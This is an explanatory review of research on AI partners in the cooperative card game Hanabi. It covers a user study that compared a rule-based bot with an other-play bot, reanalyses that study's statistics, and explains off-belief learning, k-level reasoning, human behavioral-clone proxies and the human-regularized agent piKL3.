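On seven of the eight direct questions, participants significantly favored SmartBot, even after a correction for asking several questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played Hanabi better and understood the game better. The eighth question, on mental workload, showed no significant difference. Each person answered these questions once, so the 29 answers to each are independent, which makes this the most secure result in the study.

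A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory stated that all 29 participants reported clearly preferring the rule-based bot, SmartBot. The tests in the paper show only that answers clearly favored SmartBot on average.

The preference didn't depend on scoring higher with SmartBot. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play bot, one of them twice. When asked which bot they preferred, all three gave the strongest possible answer in favor of SmartBot. Siu and colleagues list the totals for these three and for participant 2, who had the highest combined score in the study.

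| Participant | Self-rated experience | First bot | Total with other-play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (7 = strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | Other-play | 68 | 54 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | Other-play | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 7 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 6 | Other-play | 70 | 35 | 7 |

Participant 20 averaged over 23 points per game with the other-play bot and under 12 with SmartBot, but strongly preferred SmartBot. Practice doesn't explain the difference in score, because this participant played with the other-play bot first and so had more practice when playing with SmartBot. Siu and colleagues chose these four players for their high scores, so they aren't typical, but they show that a team can score very well while its human player is unhappy.

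Across all games, participants' ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), so the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Their ratings of the bot's play and of their own play had no significant correlation with the score. One possible reason is that players notice each hint their partner ignores but cannot know what another partner would have scored with the same deck.

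Many of the complaints were about ignored hints. After the other-play bot failed to act on several hints, one participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," and later, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another participant got a headache from the stress of watching the bot's bad play. Someone else called SmartBot "dumb but workable" and said the other-play bot understood the rules but didn't move like a member of a team.

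Some participants found the other-play bot undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. A low workload rating usually counts in a partner's favor, but given these comments, it could be a sign of failure here.

### Do experts judge other-play more harshly?

After each game, experienced players rated the other-play bot much lower than SmartBot, while less experienced players rated the two about the same. Siu and colleagues support this with two kinds of test.

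For the simpler analysis, the researchers divided participants into 19 "experts," who rated their experience above 5 out of 7, and 10 "novices," who rated it 5 or lower, and compared the groups' responses to five statements about each bot. Their ratings of SmartBot didn't differ significantly, but experts rated the other-play bot worse on all five statements, and four of the differences were very large (t between 5.07 and 5.86, p < 0.0001).

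Those p-values are too small. The tests have 85 degrees of freedom, which fits 87 separate ratings divided into two groups. But the 87 ratings came from 29 people who each rated the bot three times, and a person who disliked it after the first game probably still disliked it after the third. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the test statistic should shrink to

$$t_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{1 + 2\rho}}.$$

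In the worst case, each person gives the same rating three times, so $\rho = 1$ and the study has only 29 independent ratings. Dividing the test statistics by $\sqrt{3}$ reduces the four largest to between 2.9 and 3.4, with p-values of about 0.002 to 0.007. The fifth, for "the team is playing well," drops from 3.55 to 2.05, which is borderline. The difference between experts and novices is therefore less certain than the published p-values suggest, but four of the five results remain significant.

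The second kind of test is sounder. Siu and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to each of the 12 statements, treating experience as a scale instead of splitting it into two groups. The interaction between bot and experience shows whether the gap between the two bots' ratings changes with experience. It was significant for five statements, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Three would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 12 statements: good teamwork (p = 0.003), the agent not understanding the player's intentions (p = 0.002) and feeling comfortable with the agent. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for comfort, but the test statistic of 3.56 corresponds to about 0.0005.

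As Siu and colleagues describe it, this model accounts for people who give low ratings in general, but not for people who particularly dislike one of the bots. It therefore treats such a person's three low ratings of that bot as partly separate evidence, so these p-values are probably somewhat too small as well.

The interaction also makes the score result harder to interpret. Leaving aside the order of play, the model's estimate of the difference between the other-play bot and SmartBot for a player with self-rated experience $E$ is

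$$\beta_{\text{bot}} + \beta_{\text{interaction}} \times E.$$

For comfort and teamwork, the first coefficient is positive and the second is negative, so the other-play bot is ahead at $E = 0$ but does worse relative to the rule-based bot as experience rises. But the experience scale begins at 1, so the first coefficient alone gives the difference between the bots at a level of experience no player can have. If Siu and colleagues set up the score model in the same way, p = 0.709 doesn't test the average difference between the bots for these 29 people. They report no significant interaction for scores, so the conclusion may well be the same, but this possibility is another reason not to treat the p-value as evidence of equal scores.

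Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, as the psychologist Gary Klein proposed for decisions under uncertainty, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. They cite the scores as support, since experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot (r = 0.247) but not with the other-play bot (r = 0.188). The two correlations are too similar to show that experience helped more with SmartBot. With about 84 games for each bot, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 70% of the time. The printed SmartBot p-value of 0.0023 also looks like an error, since a correlation of 0.247 over 84 games gives about 0.02.

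The labels "expert" and "novice" are based on participants' ratings of themselves. Someone who chose 5 out of 7 on "I am experienced in Hanabi" counted as a novice, so real beginners may have been rare. Siu and colleagues tested the direct questions only for all 29 people together. Because 19 of them were experts, the overall preference for SmartBot could come mostly from that group.

### What players expected from a partner

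Siu and colleagues attribute the poor ratings to the fact that other-play prepares an agent for partners that are also built for zero-shot coordination. They consider human play closer to few-shot coordination, in which partners have a few chances to adjust to each other, because people agree on conventions and review their games afterward. O'Dwyer writes in *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) that a group of players typically establishes conventions, some of them almost self-evident.

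This fits the complaints about ignored hints. If the bot mostly used color hints to save cards, as one of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents did, it would probably have kept cards that experienced players wanted it to play. Beginners might be less bothered because they have fewer firm expectations. Siu and colleagues don't report which hints the bot ignored, so this is a guess.

But their explanation must be incomplete, because SmartBot makes an even stronger assumption, that its partner follows SmartBot's own rules. The participants couldn't agree on conventions with SmartBot before playing either. The results probably depend on how closely a person plays like the partner the bot assumes. SmartBot assumes a partner that follows rules a human player wrote, and an experienced human may play similarly enough for most of its inferences to work.

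Participant 20 scored twice as high with the other-play bot as with SmartBot, although a bot that kept misunderstanding people would be expected to lower their teams' scores. The bot may have made up for missed signals with strong play elsewhere, or people may have learned to rely on its hints while it ignored theirs.

Ross Allen, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that people might come to trust the bot if it could explain its moves after a game, even if it played the same way. Testing this would help show whether people disliked the bot's decisions or just couldn't understand them.

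### Two bots, several differences

The study provides little evidence on whether respecting color symmetry makes an agent a better partner. A person writing rules for Hanabi has no reason to treat red differently from blue, so SmartBot probably respects the symmetry too. If so, the two bots share the property that other-play adds and differ in almost everything else. Hu and colleagues' comparison with a self-play bot comes closer to testing that property.

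The result is also only weak evidence against learned agents in general. A person wrote SmartBot's strategy, while the other-play bot learned its own, but SmartBot's hints are probably also more like human hints, and either difference could explain the ratings. In Eger and colleagues' logs, people's plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with the best of the other two hand-written agents, so being hand-written doesn't by itself make an agent a good partner. Participants might have liked a learned agent as much as SmartBot if it had picked up human conventions.

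Siu and colleagues tested one bot of each kind, and their other-play bot came from a single training run. They had no self-play bot or human partner in the study, so they can't say whether people would have rated the other-play bot above a self-play bot, or how far SmartBot fell short of a person. In an interview for TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021), Allen said the participants "hated" the other-play bot, but he also warned against extending the result to other games or settings.

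A later experiment separates some of these factors. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses its data to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In it, 94 people each played two games with another person, two with Piers, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with a version of Rainbow that had learned Hanabi by playing with Piers. Because the learned agent trained with a partner based on human play, any difference in how people respond to it and to Piers is less likely to come from unfamiliar conventions. In their 2025 follow-up, Siu, Peña and colleagues instead looked for measures of an agent's play with other agents that correlate with people's preferences.

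## Off-belief learning and its test on a model of human play

Other-play rules out conventions that single out a color, but an agent can still learn any rule that treats the colors alike, such as "a color hint means play your fifth card". Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes further by fixing what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves. In its simplest form, the agent infers nothing beyond the literal content of the hints. Hu and colleagues report scores from games with other agents and with a model of human players, but none from games with people.

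### One assumption for the past, another for the future

Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022), a blog post by three of the researchers, explains the method with a small card game. Alice draws a card that is red or blue, and Bob, who can't see it, has to guess its color. If he is right, each wins $5. Before he guesses, Alice can send him the number 1 or 2 for free or pay $1 to show him the card.

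Self-play agents settle on a code in which 1 stands for one color and 2 for the other. Using the code costs nothing, and players who share it win every time. But agents from two separate runs have opposite codes half the time, and Bob then always guesses wrong. This lowers each player's average winnings to $2.50. If Alice shows the card instead, she is left with $4 whatever code Bob has learned.

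Off-belief learning starts from a fixed base policy, written $\pi_0$, which here moves at random. Bob interprets Alice's move as if $\pi_0$ had made it. A number picked at random carries no information about the card, so he can only guess. If Alice shows the card, he knows its color even if she chose to show it at random. In training, Alice therefore earns $2.50 on average when she sends a number and $4 when she shows the card, so she learns to show it.

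Training thus optimizes the new policy, $\pi_1$, under two assumptions: $\pi_0$ made every past move, and $\pi_1$ will make every move from now on. Let $h$ be everything a player has seen so far. Let $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ be the probabilities of the possible states of the game, including the player's own hidden cards, if $\pi_0$ had made all the moves. The value of a move $a$ is then

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\left[\, r(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(s') \,\right],$$

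where $r(s,a)$ is the number of points the move scores, $s'$ is the state that follows it, and $V^{\pi_1}(s')$ is the average number of points that $\pi_1$ goes on to score. Ordinary self-play would use $B_{\pi_1}$ in place of $B_{\pi_0}$.

Each move becomes part of the past as soon as a player makes it, so the partner interprets it as a move by $\pi_0$ too. Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in a follow-up paper, *Off-Team Learning*, that an agent then has no incentive to communicate private information through its choice of moves.

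Hu and colleagues prove that a random base policy leads to an optimal grounded policy, the best possible play for partners who draw no inferences from each other's behavior. This is very slightly inexact in Hanabi because a hint has to match at least one card. The number of hints a random player can choose from therefore depends on the partner's hand, and the choice reveals a little about that hand. For this reason, Fukushima and colleagues describe past actions as carrying almost no information beyond their literal content. The literal probabilities they computed for Eger and colleagues' game logs are an exact version of what an off-belief agent has to learn.

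### Why separate runs should agree

The result is unique because the policy can be worked out backward from the last move of a game. At that move, the player's belief about the hidden cards depends only on $\pi_0$, which never changes, so each possible move has a definite value and the best one is settled. One move earlier, the belief is again fixed and the reply is already known, so this choice is settled too. Repeating the argument back to the first move determines the whole policy.

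The argument fails for self-play because the last player's belief depends on how the partner chose earlier moves, and the partner chose them by anticipating how the last player would interpret them. Many different codes can work under this circular dependence, which off-belief learning removes.

Two training runs could still learn different policies by breaking ties between equally good moves differently. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues define the new policy to pick each move with probability proportional to $e^{Q(h,a)/T}$, where $T$ is a small positive number, so that equally good moves get equal probability.

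When the base policy is random, uniqueness also implies color symmetry. If blue hints had a special meaning under $\pi_1$, a copy with blue and green swapped would satisfy the same conditions, so the solution would not be unique. Two designers therefore need to agree only on the base policy and $T$, whereas other-play requires a list of the game's symmetries.

### Training on imagined hands

To train such an agent, Hu and colleagues let $\pi_1$ play whole games. When they calculate the value of a move, they replace the acting player's hand with an imagined one. The most literal method would be to let $\pi_0$ play the first part of each game and $\pi_1$ the rest, but the agent would then hardly ever see the later stages of a good game, because random players soon lose all three lives.

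They first train a separate network, the belief model, on games played by $\pi_0$. It learns to predict a player's hand from what that player has seen. Each turn of a training game then has four steps:

1. The belief model draws a possible hand for the player whose turn it is, as if $\pi_0$ had made all the earlier moves.
2. In a copy of the game with this hand, the player makes the move that $\pi_1$ chooses. The partner, who can see the imagined hand, also replies with $\pi_1$.
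3. The points from these two moves, plus the network's estimate of what the position is worth on the player's next turn, become the target that the network learns to predict.
4. The real game continues with the real cards.

Hu and colleagues call the imagined pair of moves a fictitious transition. If the partner starts hinting "blue" whenever the player's leftmost card is playable, playing that card after the hint would succeed in the real game. But in the imagined hand it could be any card the literal hints allow, so playing it usually loses a life. As a result, the player never learns the code, and the partner gains nothing by using it.

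However, the belief model is approximate, and the uniqueness proof doesn't cover its errors. It learns from random games that score close to zero but has to predict hands in games where $\pi_1$ scores about 20. Cui and colleagues deliberately made this mismatch worse by cutting the lives from three to two and turning off the check that rejects impossible hands. The belief model could then produce a valid hand on only about 83% of turns. The first-level agents averaged 16.71 with agents from other runs, compared with 20.17 when the check was on.

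### How higher levels add inference

The first new policy, called level 1, can become the base policy for another round of training. A level-2 player interprets past moves as if a level-1 player had made them, a level-3 player as if a level-2 player had, and so on.

In the red-hint example, you learn at the start of the game that one of your cards is red, and the card is playable with probability 0.3. A level-1 player interprets the hint as if it came from a partner who moves at random. Such a partner is just as likely to give the hint when the card is a red 4 as when it is a red 1, so the player's estimate stays at 0.3.

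A level-1 partner doesn't try to send signals, but its hints still follow a pattern because facts about some cards are more useful than facts about others. Suppose it gives this hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, a level-2 player calculates

$$P(\text{playable} \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.18}{0.25} = 0.72.$$

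The hint lowers the chance that playing the card loses a life from 70% to 28%. The partner gives the hint six times as often for playable cards as for unplayable ones, which raises the odds that the card is playable from 3:7 to 18:7. Only the ratio of these two rates affects the change in odds.

If level-2 players often play a card after this hint, they also have a reason to give it more selectively. If the rates become 80% and 2% (again, invented numbers), a level-3 player puts the probability at about 0.94. The players now have something close to the human convention that a color hint means "play this card", and they reached it without an arbitrary choice. Real agents may not develop this particular convention, but whatever they develop at each level builds on habits at the level below, so separate runs should develop the same conventions.

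A partner who infers less will miss some of these signals. A level-2 player can interpret a level-1 partner's hints correctly because it assumes its partner plays at level 1. But the level-1 partner takes every hint literally, so it may leave the red 1 in its hand. How well an off-belief agent plays with people therefore depends partly on how closely its level matches the inferences they make.

### K-level reasoning from the same starting point

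In k-level reasoning, each agent trains with the agent one level below for the whole game, so a level-1 agent learns to play as if its partner will keep moving at random.

In the card game, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the card, so she sees no point in paying to show it. A level-2 Alice knows that Bob will use what he sees, so she pays. But level-2 Bob has practiced with a level-1 Alice whose choice between 1 and 2 made no difference to her. If her choice happens to depend on the card's color, he can learn to exploit that, which starts a private code. A level-3 Alice can then use the code instead of paying a dollar to show the card.

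Level-1 agents have the same problem in Hanabi, since a hint is wasted on a partner who moves at random. Hu and colleagues tried k-level training for the other-play paper, partly because it had produced human-like decisions in other settings, but it didn't lead to high cross-play scores in Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* later got much better results by changing when each level is trained.

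Its sequential version trains each level for 24 hours before starting the next. Each level-5 agent learned the quirks of the level-4 agent it trained with, so the level-5 agents averaged 22.77 with their training partners but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They bombed out in 0.4% of games with familiar partners and 19.8% with unfamiliar ones, though the second figure is very uncertain (± 18.0).

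In the synchronous version, all the levels train at the same time, for 24 hours in total. The same comparison then gives 23.47 and 23.16, and bombing out stays below 1% with unfamiliar partners. The paper attributes this partly to each level's partner changing throughout training, which keeps the level from relying on the partner's quirks. The partner's moves are also close to random early in training, so they reveal less about the cards. As evidence, the paper reports that belief models trained on level-1 agents predicted the cards less well with a series of training snapshots than with the final agent.

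The table shows how scores rise with each level. Cui and colleagues trained the table's off-belief agents. They report cross-play scores and the percentage gap between self-play and cross-play, and the self-play column is calculated from those two figures. All the cross-play scores are for agents from separate runs of the same method.

| Level | Off-belief self-play | Off-belief cross-play | Synchronous k-level self-play | Synchronous k-level cross-play |
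|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.59 | 21.50 | 3.95 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 23.86 | 23.75 | 14.97 | 15.67 |
| 3 | 24.20 | 24.10 | 20.00 | 20.67 |
| 4 | 24.25 | 24.03 | 21.28 | 21.05 |
| 5 | 24.30 | 23.99 | 22.29 | 22.14 |

Both methods start with random play, but off-belief learning assumes that the partner will play competently on future turns. At level 1, this assumption raises the score by about 17 points, to 21.5, even though the agents use almost nothing but literal information. Inferring a partner's reasons adds about 2.6 points by level 3.

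After level 3, off-belief agents keep improving slightly with their own copies but not with agents from other runs, which Cui and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The gap between the two scores is about 0.3 points at level 5, so separate runs reach nearly the same policy. For basic SAD agents trained by self-play, the gap was more than 21 points.

### A model built from Board Game Arena games

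To estimate how well their agents would play with people, Hu and colleagues used a human proxy, a model that stands in for human players. They built it by behavioral cloning, which trains a network to predict the move a human made, using 240,954 two-player games from the online board game site Board Game Arena. *K-level Reasoning* used 208,974 games from the same site for its clone, so the two clones are different models.

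For each turn of a recorded game, the network receives what the player had seen up to that point and assigns a probability to every possible move. Training raises the probability of the move the player made. Each game provides two examples, one from each player's point of view.

*K-level Reasoning* tested its clone after each pass through the data and kept the version that scored highest when paired with a copy of itself. That version may not be the one that best predicts how people play.

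Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a closely related clone in more detail in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They collected about 240,000 Board Game Arena games without filtering out weak players, trained the clone on 235,000 of them and stopped when it most accurately predicted moves in a separate set of games. In another 4,000 games, it correctly predicted 63.63% of moves. Even a good model would miss some moves, because two sensible players can choose differently in the same position.

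This clone averaged 19.72 points with its own copy, while the games it learned from averaged only 15.88. Hu and colleagues explain that the clone always makes the move to which it assigns the highest probability. If 60% of players in some position would make a safe discard and 10% would take a reckless risk, the clone would always discard and never take the risk. It also plays with a partner that has exactly its own habits, an advantage that strangers on a website don't have.

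The clone is therefore more like a majority vote than a typical player. It plays more consistently than many of the people it learned from, and it may mix the habits of groups that follow different conventions. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* later built proxies by combining behavioral cloning with reinforcement learning, but the off-belief and k-level results come from tests with clones trained by behavioral cloning alone.

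### What color shuffling hides

Hu and colleagues shuffled the colors in the human games too. Each time training uses a recorded game, the program randomly relabels the five colors, both in what the player saw and in the move the clone has to predict, so one game can appear in 120 versions. The shuffling seems to help, since the clone for their off-belief paper scored 21.01 with a copy of itself when trained with shuffling and 19.93 when trained without it.

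But shuffling also removes any special meaning that people give to particular colors. Suppose that players who could equally well hint "red" or "blue" chose "red" 70% of the time, perhaps because red stands out. If the program swaps the two names in half the records, the share of "red" becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5,$$

and the clone learns no preference. The same happens to a code. If players used red hints as warnings and blue hints to mean "play", the shuffled records would link both meanings to every color equally often. The clone would learn a blend of the two that applies to all colors.

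The clone therefore can't be used to tell whether people treat the colors alike, because shuffling makes it do so regardless. Other-play and off-belief agents tested with this clone would not lose points for ignoring a color code that human players use. Shuffling raised the score by about one point, but the extra training data could have done that even if people had color preferences. One could check directly by counting, in the original records, how often players chose each color in positions where two colors are interchangeable.

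Such preferences may well be rare in Hanabi, because known human conventions depend on other things. That is a reason to expect color symmetry in people, but the clone's scores add no evidence for it.

### About 16 points with the clone

*K-level Reasoning* compared other-play, off-belief learning and its own methods on the same tests, in which a team that bombs out scores zero. Its most successful agent trains at the same time as the five k-level agents and partners with all of them, playing about 37% of its games with level 5, another 37% with level 4 and the rest with lower levels.

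| Method | Self-play | Same-method cross-play | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Sequential k-level, level 5 | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Synchronous k-level, level 5 | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Synchronous k-level with an extra partner | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |

Other-play agents score 21.77 with each other but 8.55 with the clone. Sequential k-level agents score much lower than other-play agents in cross-play but more than four points higher with the clone. Agents from separate other-play runs probably share a way of using hints that the clone doesn't.

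The paper's tests with Rank Bot and its color-hinting counterpart, Color Bot, fit this explanation. Other-play agents averaged 4.05 with Color Bot, while level-4 off-belief agents averaged 21.78 with Color Bot and 14.46 with Rank Bot. The off-belief agents therefore seem better prepared for a partner who relies on color hints. If people on Board Game Arena often hint a color to get a card played, this could explain much of the difference with the clone.

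The off-belief score varies a little between papers. Hu and colleagues report 16.76 for level 4, *K-level Reasoning* reports 16.00, and Cui and colleagues report 16.19. *K-level Reasoning* claims that its best agent set a new record with the clone. This holds within its own comparison, where the agent scores 16.59 and leads by 0.59 points, but that score is below the one in the original off-belief paper. With differences this small between tests, neither method is clearly the better partner for a human-like player.

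Sixteen points is also well below what is possible with such a partner. The clones scored about 20 or 21 with copies of themselves. Hu and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents trained on human data scored about 23 with a similar, slightly weaker clone. Those agents had practiced with human-like play, whereas the off-belief agents first met it in the test.

Much of the shortfall comes from games that bomb out and score zero. Cui and colleagues paired each of five off-belief agents with the clone for 5,000 games and counted 6,144 bombouts. This must be the total for all 25,000 games, or about a quarter of them. The overall average was 16.19, so the teams averaged about 21.5 points in the games they survived.

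Cui and colleagues attribute only 663 of these bombouts, or 10.8%, to the off-belief agent and the rest to the clone. Some of the clone's share may come from misunderstood hints rather than blunders, and the counts can't separate the two. For example, if the off-belief agent hints "red" to share a fact and the clone takes it to mean "play this card", the clone loses the life.

### How Meta described the result

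In its April 2022 post, Meta AI wrote that off-belief learning significantly improves how well an agent collaborates with a human proxy policy, without using human data. This is a fair summary of the scores. Only the clone used to test the agents needed records of human play.

The post then makes a stronger claim, that many Hanabi players found these agents more intuitive to play with than earlier agents. It doesn't give the number of players, the questions they answered or any ratings. Meta AI also released a demo in which anyone could play with an off-belief agent, so the claim may come from informal comments. People who comment on a Hanabi demo are unlikely to be typical players.

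Scores with the clone can't support this claim, because they don't measure what people think of the agent as a partner. Even high scores with real people wouldn't have been enough, since some of Siu and colleagues' highest scorers with the other-play bot still preferred SmartBot. Siu, Peña and colleagues later collected ratings of an off-belief agent from people who had played with it.

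## The human-regularized agent piKL3 with 56 players and with experts

Off-belief learning uses no records of human play, and its agents score about 16 points with a clone of human players. An agent can also train directly with such a clone, and in 2022 Hu and colleagues tested two such agents with people. BR-BC learns to score as high as possible with the clone, while piKL3 is also penalized for moves the clone is unlikely to make.

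In their NeurIPS workshop paper, Hu and colleagues claim that piKL3 is a better partner for strangers than human experts are, and a better partner for experts than BR-BC is. piKL3 had the higher average score in both comparisons, but neither lead is large relative to the noise.

### Training with a clone and exploiting it

BR-BC is short for a best response to a behavioral clone. Researchers freeze the clone and train a reinforcement learning agent over a huge number of games with it. Because the clone never changes, the agent can treat it as part of the game, like the deck. If the clone behaved exactly as people do, training would produce the best possible partner for them.

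Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the idea in a simple environment based on the video game Overcooked, in which players cook together. Agents designed to play with a model of human players did significantly better with that model than agents trained with copies of themselves did. The advantage was smaller with real people, so some of it may depend on quirks of the model.

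A clone learns only from positions that people reached in the recorded games. Its network will still produce a move in any other position, but the training data doesn't determine which one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a clone discards its oldest card whenever its partner repeats a hint. People rarely repeat hints, so the recorded games would have had little effect on this habit. An agent that plays millions of games with the clone will eventually repeat a hint, and if the discard helps even slightly, the agent will learn to repeat hints on purpose. This raises its score with the clone, but a person in the clone's place would only see a partner waste a hint token.

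Self-play produces private codes in much the same way, but here only one player is learning. Hu and colleagues warn that such moves could confuse people, push them away from their usual play, or even make them quit because their partner seems to make no sense.

People also do things that a clone never does. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the paths that human players and learned human models took in Overcooked and found that the models didn't fully cover what people did. An agent trained as a best response to such a model gets no practice with the behavior the model lacks.

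In Hanabi, BR-BC averaged 23.19 points with the clone it trained with, although the clone averages 19.72 with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that BR-BC may be overfitting to the clone. The higher score alone doesn't show overfitting, because a strong player should improve a weak team. But the best response they trained for piKL3 reached at most 23.34, with a human model that scores 22.66 with a copy of itself. BR-BC nearly matched this with a partner about three points weaker, which makes it plausible that BR-BC exploits the clone to some extent.

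### Kantack's clone of himself

In 2021, Nicholas Kantack trained an agent, Cyclone, with a much smaller clone. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes Cyclone, which won an internal contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It rates every legal move on 12 factors, such as the chance that the move plays a playable card, or that a hint singles out a card the partner can play. To make the clone, Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and adjusted the weights of the factors until the program chose his move 64.2% of the time. He then adjusted the weights of another version so that it scored well with the clone.

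The second version discarded more readily than he did, probably so that its partner would discard less, and it put over six times as much weight on the partner playing a playable card. It was also less likely than a self-play version to play a card just because a hint had singled it out, since people more often single out cards that aren't playable.

In the contest, 21 people who were new to the agents played with Cyclone and six other agents. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about four more than an agent the paper calls SAD "off-belief". That label combines the names of two methods, so it is hard to tell which agent Cyclone beat.

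Cyclone has only 12 weights, so it probably has little room to learn an elaborate code that works only with the clone. BR-BC is a large neural network without that limit. Penalizing unlikely moves is another way to keep an agent close to human play.

### The piKL rule

The penalty comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their method, piKL, weighs how good a move is against how likely a person would be to make it. The likelihood comes from an anchor policy, usually a clone of human players, which gives move $a$ the probability $\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)$ in the current position. The value $Q(a)$ is the number of points the team can expect after the move. The rule is

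$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{anc}}(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the pull toward the anchor. With a very large $\lambda$, the agent plays like the anchor. With $\lambda$ close to zero, it plays whatever has the highest value.

The formula is the solution to a trade-off. Suppose the agent chooses its probabilities $P$ to maximize

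$$\sum_a P(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $P$ has moved from the anchor and is the "KL" in piKL3. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't raise the total, so $\ln P(a)$ must equal $\ln \pi_{\text{anc}}(a) + Q(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant, the same for every move. Taking the exponential of both sides gives the rule.

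Suppose the clone gives a routine hint a probability of 0.7 and another move 0.3. The hint is worth 20 points and the other move 21.

- At $\lambda = 2$, the extra point multiplies the second move's weight by $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ relative to the hint's. That makes it $0.3 \times 1.65 \approx 0.49$, still below 0.7, so the hint remains the likelier choice, at 59%.
- At $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and the second move's weight rises to about 2.22. Its probability is now 76%.

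A greedy version of the rule always makes the most likely move, which is the one with the highest $Q(a) + \lambda \ln \pi_{\text{anc}}(a)$. The second term expresses the human preference in points. Here it gives the hint a bonus of $\lambda \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about $0.85\lambda$, over the other move. The bonus is 1.7 points at $\lambda = 2$, so the rule selects the hint, and 0.4 points at $\lambda = 0.5$, so it selects the other move. The choice changes at a $\lambda$ of about 1.18, where the bonus equals the one-point difference in $Q$.

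Jacob and colleagues tested the rule in Hanabi by adding it to a search method called SPARTA. Before each move, the program samples hands it might be holding, tries every legal move and plays the game to the end many times, with the clone choosing both players' moves. The average result for each move is $Q$. They measured how often the rule's top choice matched the human move in 4,000 recorded games, and what two players scored together when both searched and always took the top choice.

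| $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (search without an anchor) | 25.30% | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.04% | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.22% | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.44% | 22.93 |
| Clone without search | 63.63% | 19.72 |

At $\lambda = 2$, the search scores more than three points higher than the clone and predicts human moves almost as well. At $\lambda = 10$, it still scores 21.98, with no measurable loss in prediction.

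Without an anchor, two searching players do hardly better than two clones. Each searches assuming its partner will play like the clone, but the partner is searching too and plays quite differently. The anchor keeps both players close enough to the clone for that assumption to be roughly right. Jacob and colleagues looked at the games and found that search mostly avoided the clone's mistakes while keeping its human-style signals. It was particularly good at not losing the third life, where good and bad moves differ most in value.

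In the same tests, the clone's average score with its own copy fell from 19.72 to 8.81 when it picked moves at random according to its predicted probabilities instead of always making the most likely move. That is well below the 15.88 of the people it learned from. A small chance of a terrible move on every turn adds up over a game, so a clone can play much worse than the people it imitates even if its moves are about right on average.

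### The three steps of piKL3

piKL3 applies the rule in three places: in the human model, in the agent's training and during play.

To build a human model with several skill levels, Hu and colleagues first generated 250,000 games in which both players searched with the piKL rule, using the clone as the anchor. They drew each player's $\lambda$ at random from values around 1, 2, 5 or 10. The lower a player's $\lambda$, the more it relies on search rather than the clone, and the stronger the human it represents. The program simulated 10,000 continuations for each move, and generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

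They then trained a new network to imitate these games. One of its inputs sets which of the four values of $\lambda$ to imitate, so the same network can play at four levels. When paired with a copy of itself, it averages 21.81 points at the weakest level and 22.66 at the strongest.

Even the weakest level plays better than the original clone. Hu and colleagues describe the levels as ranging from average to exceptional players, but these scores suggest that none plays like a beginner.

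**A regularized best response.** The agent next learns to play with this human model, which switches to a random level at the start of each game. Training is ordinary Q-learning, in which a network learns the value of each move, with one change. Where the standard method assumes that the agent will make the highest-valued move on its next turn, this version assumes that it will make

$$a' = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(a) + \lambda \ln \pi_{\text{BC}}(a) \,\right],$$

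where $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the original clone. The agent also uses this formula to choose its moves.

Here $\lambda$ is only 0.1. If the clone gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the human preference is worth less than a tenth of a point, so the agent is practically free to choose the better one. But a move with a probability of only 0.001 is penalized by $0.1 \times \ln 700 \approx 0.66$ points relative to the 0.7 move. A strange signal is then not worthwhile if it gains only a few hundredths of a point by exploiting the human model, but it still is if it gains a full point, so the penalty discourages private codes without ruling them out.

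People will still lead the agent into positions unlike any in its training, where its network may choose very bad moves. piKL3 therefore searches before each move, simulating 5,000 continuations in which the partner follows the human model. The human model used in this search has no skill input, so piKL3 doesn't have to guess how good the person is.

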